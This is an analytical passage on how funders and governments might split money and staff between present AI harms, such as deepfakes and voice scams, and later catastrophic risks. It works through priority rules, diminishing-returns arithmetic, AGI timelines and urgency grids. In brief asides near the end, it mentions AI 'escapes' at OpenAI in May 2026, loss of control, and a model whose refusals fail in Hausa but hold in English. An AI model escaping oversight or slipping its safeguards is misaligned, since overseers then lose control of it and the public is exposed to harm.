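| Lexical priority | Spends all $100 million on present harms, as long as more money would reduce them at all |
| Greater weight | Counts a present injury as, say, three later ones, then funds whatever prevents the most |
| First in time | Works on present harms now and turns to later risks in a later year |
| A minimum | Pays for a basic standard, such as help for every deepfake victim within 48 hours, then decides freely about the rest |
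| Best use of the next unit | Gives each further million to whichever work would gain the most from it |

### Lexical priority and its alternatives

Lexical priority is named after the order of words in a dictionary, where every word that begins with *a* comes before every word that begins with *b*, whatever letters follow. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, ranked his principles of justice this way, with equal liberty ahead of the principle that governs economic inequality. A society turns to a lower principle only when it has fully met the higher one. Rawls recognized that this ranking works only if the higher principle sets a limited requirement that people can fulfil. Otherwise, "later principles will never come into play".

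Under lexical priority, the foundation would spend all $100 million on present harms every year and never spend anything on later risks, because there will always be another fraud that more money could prevent. By contrast, a country can finish giving every adult the vote and then turn to incomes.

Another problem is that most grants offer only a chance of preventing harm. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to handle such chances, and none would work well for the foundation. If any chance of preventing a present harm is enough, the foundation must fund a scheme with a one-in-a-billion chance of helping one victim before it spends anything on preventing a future war. If a grant must be certain to prevent a present harm, the priority never applies, because no grant is certain to work.

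The foundation could instead set a threshold, such as a 50% chance of sparing at least one victim. But then its decision depends on how it groups its grants. If two independent grants each have a 40% chance, it may reject each one when it considers them separately. Together they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so it has to fund the pair.

Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, replies that a theory can avoid such problems if it lets people ignore sufficiently small risks, though he doesn't argue that anything really has lexical priority. He would judge how small a risk is by how abnormal the event would be, rather than by its probability. This might excuse the foundation from funding the one-in-a-billion scheme, but the foundation would still have plenty of ordinary fraud to fight. In Smith's main example, saving one life comes before sparing any number of people a mild headache. That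 is plausible because a headache is trivial, whereas the later risks from AI include mass death.

A minimum keeps much of the appeal of lexical priority, because it is a limited requirement of the kind Rawls had in mind. If helping every deepfake victim within 48 hours costs $30 million, the foundation still has $70 million for other work. But it should review the standard each year. If the number of victims tripled and the cost per victim stayed the same, meeting it would cost $90 million and leave only $10 million for everything else.

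When people say that present victims have a special claim to help, most of them probably mean that present harms should get greater weight. If an injury now counts three times as much as one later, a grant that prevents 100 injuries now is better than one that prevents an expected 250 later, but worse than one that prevents an expected 400. The number three is hard to justify, but stating it lets other people challenge it, which they can't do if the foundation says only that it cares more about present victims.

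Funders often consider how much good the next dollar would do. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the funder raised its 2026 giving through GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion. The funder did so mainly because it expects donors to give much more in the future. It also wanted the last dollar it gives through GiveWell to do about as much good as the last dollar it spends on its other work in global health and wellbeing. If one did more good than the other, the funder could help more people just by moving money.

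The programmes in that example provide vaccines and bednets, but a funder could apply the same rule to AI. "Present harms first" would then mean that the next dollar would do the most good if spent on present harms. That could be true even if most of the budget already went to preventing catastrophes, and it could stop being true next year.

### Dividing a budget when returns diminish

The first million dollars for a cause usually does more good than the fiftieth, because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. In a simple model, the good done grows with the square root of the money, so four times the money does twice as much good. If the foundation gives *x* of its 100 units to present harms and the rest to later risks, the total good is

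*a*√*x* + *b*√(100 − *x*),

where *a* and *b* measure how much good each kind of work does for a given amount of money. At the best split, moving a little money in either direction gains nothing. That happens when *a*/√*x* equals *b*/√(100 − *x*), which gives

*x* = 100*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

| Value of work on later risks | Units for present harms | Units for later risks |
|---|---|---|
| The same (*b* = *a*) | 50 | 50 |
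| Twice as high | 20 | 80 |
| Three times as high | 10 | 90 |
| Ten times as high | 1 | 99 |

Someone who thinks work on later risks is twice as valuable should therefore still spend 20 units on present harms. Mistakes about the weights also reduce the total less than people might expect. If *b* is twice *a*, an even split achieves 95% of the best possible total, and spending everything on later risks achieves 89%.

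The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Economists often describe this with a number, η (eta). When spending doubles, the value of the next unit falls by 29% if η is 0.5, which is the square-root case, and by half if η is 1, which is the logarithmic case. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that such curves arise if a field has a few superb projects and a great many mediocre ones, in a pattern called a power law, and funders take the best first. It reports that Coefficient Giving, under its old name, used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell in 2021 and later described returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. If work on later risks is twice as valuable, the share for present harms changes as follows:

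| How returns diminish | η | Units for present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| As in the 2021 estimate for GiveWell | 0.375 | 14 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 20 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 33 |

These figures are one funder's assumptions about its own grants. Nobody seems to have measured such a curve for policing deepfakes or testing advanced models, so the 20 units are an illustration, not a recommendation.

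The square-root curve is also unrealistic for work that needs a minimum number of people. Suppose a deepfake unit can't operate on less than 25 units of money. A foundation that gave it 20 would waste the money. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the total good would be 17.9, compared with 20 if all the money went to later risks and 22.3 if the foundation rounded up to 25. It would be better to drop the deepfake unit only if it needed more than 64.

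A charity may also be able to use only a limited amount of money. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes models in which returns change gradually from models with a funding gap, and advises people to say which they are using. A gradual model would misrepresent a legal clinic that needs five lawyers to take every case it receives, because the fifth lawyer may be nearly as useful as the first and the sixth almost useless.

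The formula also assumes that nobody else is spending money, which can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose other funders have already put 300 units into later risks and nothing into present harms. The foundation's 100 units bring the total to 400. If work on later risks is twice as valuable, the best overall split is 80 units for present harms and 320 for later risks, so the foundation should give 80 to present harms and 20 to later risks. If it were the only funder, it should give 20 to present harms and 80 to later risks. A foundation can therefore put most of its own money into present harms even though it thinks most of the world's spending should go to later risks.

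All these calculations need a common scale for *a* and *b*, and some people doubt that one exists. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes dividing money among several "worldviews", such as one that favours measurable gains in health and another that favours preventing global catastrophes. The funder roughly judges how credible each worldview is instead of converting them all into one unit. It admits that this won't do the most good by any single standard. It also gives the counterargument that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock.

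That argument is weak here, since nobody knows which kind of work on AI will do the most good. But people who disagree about which worldview is credible will also disagree about the split, so this method doesn't settle the dispute. It does give a funder a reason not to spend everything on the worldview it favours.

### Whether work on the long run can wait

Dealing with present harms first in time sounds like an easy compromise, but the opportunity to influence the long run may not last. Suppose it closes each year with probability *q*. The chance that it stays open for ten years is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, so waiting ten years loses it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰:

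| Yearly chance of closing (*q*) | Even odds of closing by | Chance lost by waiting ten years | How many times better later work must be to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2061 | 18% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 2040 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 20% | early 2030 | 89% | 9.3 |
| 30% | late 2028 | 97% | 35 |

Forecasts for AGI suggest very different values of *q*, if the opportunity closes when AGI arrives. The opportunity might close then, for instance, if whoever controlled AGI no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or roughly 2% a year. If Hassabis's "two to three years" means a 50% chance by then, the rate is between 20% and 30% a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything imply at least 30% a year.

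A longtermist might still have a good reason to wait. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years on a danger still decades away may find that she studied the wrong version of it, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

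If waiting makes research ten times as valuable, that gain easily justifies a ten-year delay at a *q* of 5% and barely justifies one at 20%. But the size of the gain is related to *q*. Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. If AGI is only three years away, researchers can already study systems fairly close to it, so they have much less to gain from waiting.

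Ord also thought that some work is worth more if done early, including finding out which problems matter, training people, gaining political influence and attracting others to the cause. Work on present harms can do several of these things, for example by giving a new regulator experienced inspectors and a system for reporting incidents. So even a longtermist should deal with present harms first if she thinks the opportunity will probably stay open and expects later research to be much better, or if the present work builds something the later work needs. At a *q* of 20%, she would need a strong case that the present work does this.

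The choice also depends on whether resources can be saved for later. A regulator can't save this year's staff time for 2036, so when there is no useful long-run work to do, it loses nothing by using that time on present harms. A foundation with a fixed endowment can invest its money, so any dollar it spends on present harms is no longer available for later work.

Even people who care only about those now alive should sometimes put present harms second. Suppose a fraud programme prevents 100 serious injuries, such as suicides and breakdowns, each year it runs. Preparing for an AI disaster would prevent an expected 1,000 equally serious injuries to people now living, provided the work starts before the opportunity closes. A government can start one programme this year and the other next year. Delaying the fraud programme would allow 100 injuries. Delaying the preparation would allow an expected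 1,000 × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the opportunity closes during that year. That is 20 injuries if *q* is 2% and 200 if it is 20%, so the preparation should come first if *q* is above 10%. A critic of longtermism could dispute the 1,000 or the 20%, but denying that future generations count wouldn't change the result, because the calculation includes only people now alive.

The prospect of early AGI can also be a reason to spend on present needs sooner. Coefficient Giving argues that if people manage the arrival of very powerful AI safely, the world could become much richer and poor countries might need less aid. In that case, a dollar spent on vaccines would do more good now than in ten years. The funder is expanding its work on both present needs and AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments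 to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. One of its teams plans for powerful AI within the next few years, while others hedge across earlier and later dates.

The date of AGI affects which projects are worth doing as well as how much to spend. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that outreach to students is worth much less if AGI comes in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045, because the students would have little time to start careers. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth most if AGI comes soon.

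A funder doesn't have to pick one date for when AI will transform the world. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to be sure of the date, and that this uncertainty matters most when people plan a whole portfolio of work together. Suppose a funder thinks *q* is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The chance of losing the opportunity within ten years is then the average of 18% and 89%, or 54%. Averaging the two rates first would overstate this chance, because a steady rate of 11% gives 69%. With a 54% chance of loss, postponing all work on the long run would be reckless, but projects that take ten years to produce results can still be worthwhile because there is a 46% chance that the opportunity will last.

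Treating *q* as constant is a simplification, because opportunities often open and close around particular events, such as the drafting of a law. The European Commission's consultation on its deepfake ban closes on 8 January 2027, so anyone who wants to influence the guidelines should write to the Commission before then, whatever they think about AGI.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

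The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests choosing a response to each situation instead of ranking present harms against later ones. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. One of the project's leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, urged in 2019 that people with near-term and long-term concerns learn from each other.

Its grid has two dimensions. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people a harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The table gives one possible example of each combination:

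| | Limited consequences that people can correct | Widespread consequences that are hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | *Respond quickly:* criminals imitate officials' voices to steal money | *Put safeguards in place before release:* a new model might help someone design a pathogen |
| **Lower urgency** | *Manage routinely and review:* a shop's chatbot gives the wrong delivery date | *Monitor for years and adjust early:* AI gradually reduces the number of jobs for young people |

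Voice scams call for a fast response because criminals can repeat them easily. The FBI has recorded campaigns that imitate senior American officials since April 2025. Platforms and police can share reports, block similar messages and warn likely victims. A shop that uses a chatbot just needs someone to check its answers and handle complaints.

If a model might help design a pathogen, it would be too late to act after the first victim. The World Internet Conference recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and deciding in advance which results would trigger restrictions or a delay. It also says that developers should keep the ability to shut a system down, and that people should approach work that could lead to superintelligence cautiously until they have established that it is safe and controllable.

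The job losses require patience because their causes are hard to identify. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those lost jobs, but the study couldn't separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. A government that follows such figures can expand training before it knows exactly how much of the decline AI caused.

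The grid improves on a simple choice between now and later. Voice scams and lost jobs may both be present harms, but they need different responses. A danger that hasn't hurt anyone can still be urgent if there is little time to prevent it. Situations can also move between cells. A bank's chatbot may cause only small problems, but the World Internet Conference notes that a few suppliers provide most of the chips, cloud services and models behind such systems. If many banks depend on the same supplier, one failure could affect them all at once.

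Neither dimension includes likelihood, however. A disaster with a 10% chance and one with a 0.001% chance can fall into the same cell, although no sensible government would spend the same amount on each. The World Internet Conference also sets no numerical thresholds, so two officials could put the same risk in different cells. Judging consequences by the individual incident can make voice scams look minor even if thousands of small thefts add up to a huge loss. The grid therefore helps a government choose what kind of action to take, but not how much to spend on it.

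### Countries with few specialists

The best response also depends on what a government can do. In their study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" safety problems, such as disinformation, biased software and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weaker democratic control and advanced AI that pursues the wrong goals. The national strategies they read mostly cover proximate problems, if they cover safety at all, and contain little sustained discussion of structural ones.

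Governments have a practical reason to put present harms first. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims, and officials can often deal with them under familiar kinds of law. These harms often hurt politicians too, which gives governments a further reason to act. But no national parliament can stop a foreign company from becoming too powerful or losing control of its AI. Most of the advanced models that African countries use come from elsewhere, so their ministries usually cannot inspect them before release.

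Iluobe and Selvan argue that surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs are already hurting people, and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. This is their reply to the view that AI safety is a luxury, which governments will address once people have hospitals and electricity. They add that the supposed trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly political, because large technology companies influence which problems governments take seriously.

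Iluobe and Selvan give convincing evidence that some harms can't wait. For example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. But this evidence supports putting present harms first at least as much as it supports work on structural risks. They go too far when they call the trade-off between the two "largely artificial". If the only three people in a ministry who understand AI are all dealing with an election, nobody is left to study loss of control.

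A country in that position should usually put its own staff on present harms and rely on others for most testing of advanced models. In the square-root example, the foundation could rely on other funders in the same way. But Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African settings, partly because of differences in language and infrastructure. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but not in Hausa. They also note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, so most African governments have little say in what the network tests. Several countries could share a small team that adapts the tests and speaks for all of them.

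Some structural risks also take little work to reduce at the right moment. Suppose a government is about to sign a fifteen-year contract for a foreign company to run its digital identity system. A lawyer might need only a week to add a clause letting the government leave after three years and take the data. Once officials have built tax, health and voting services around the system, leaving could take a decade. Spending a week on that clause may be better than spending another week answering complaints, even for a government that generally puts present harms first.

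Richer countries have gaps too. The World Internet Conference used public information to assess the readiness of 24 countries and found that high-income countries were better prepared overall. About two-thirds of the 24 had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments seem to find it easier to write rules than to learn from failures, though public documents may not show everything they do.

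### Whether every institution needs the same ranking

Institutions can set different priorities without contradicting each other. The law requires a consumer regulator to deal with unsafe products, and the regulator would be failing at its job if it moved half its inspectors to biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced systems, and it would be odd for its scientists to handle complaints about chatbots instead. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends dividing responsibilities according to what each body controls, what information it can get and how well it can respond.

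Foundations have more freedom because they can pay for what regulators and other donors neglect. If governments are testing models but nobody is helping deepfake victims find lawyers, a foundation can put present harms first in its own budget without claiming that they matter most.

Having several rankings also protects against mistakes. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discusses Jack Lewars's concern that when one funder controls much of a field's money, its errors can spread throughout the field. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* points out that AI safety has funders besides Coefficient Giving, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. If it misjudged which risks matter, many organizations would make the same mistake.

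Separate institutions need to agree on what to do when their work conflicts. Suppose a privacy regulator orders a company to delete old conversations with its chatbot, while a security institute wants to search them for signs that the chatbot helped someone plan an attack. They need a rule about who may see the conversations and for how long. They can agree on this rule without deciding whether privacy matters more than preventing attacks.

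They also need to make somebody responsible for each problem. A near miss such as the escapes at OpenAI in May 2026 is outside a consumer regulator's job, and a security institute can act on one only if it hears about it and has the power to respond. Each body could follow its mandate perfectly and still leave such a case unaddressed.

In a democracy, ministers and parliament usually decide how to divide public money among these bodies. They could ask each body what it would do with five more staff. The consumer regulator might clear a backlog of 400 deepfake complaints, while the security institute might test new models for biological dangers a month before release instead of a week. Ministers would still have to decide which matters more, but they would be comparing two specific pieces of work and could choose differently the following year.
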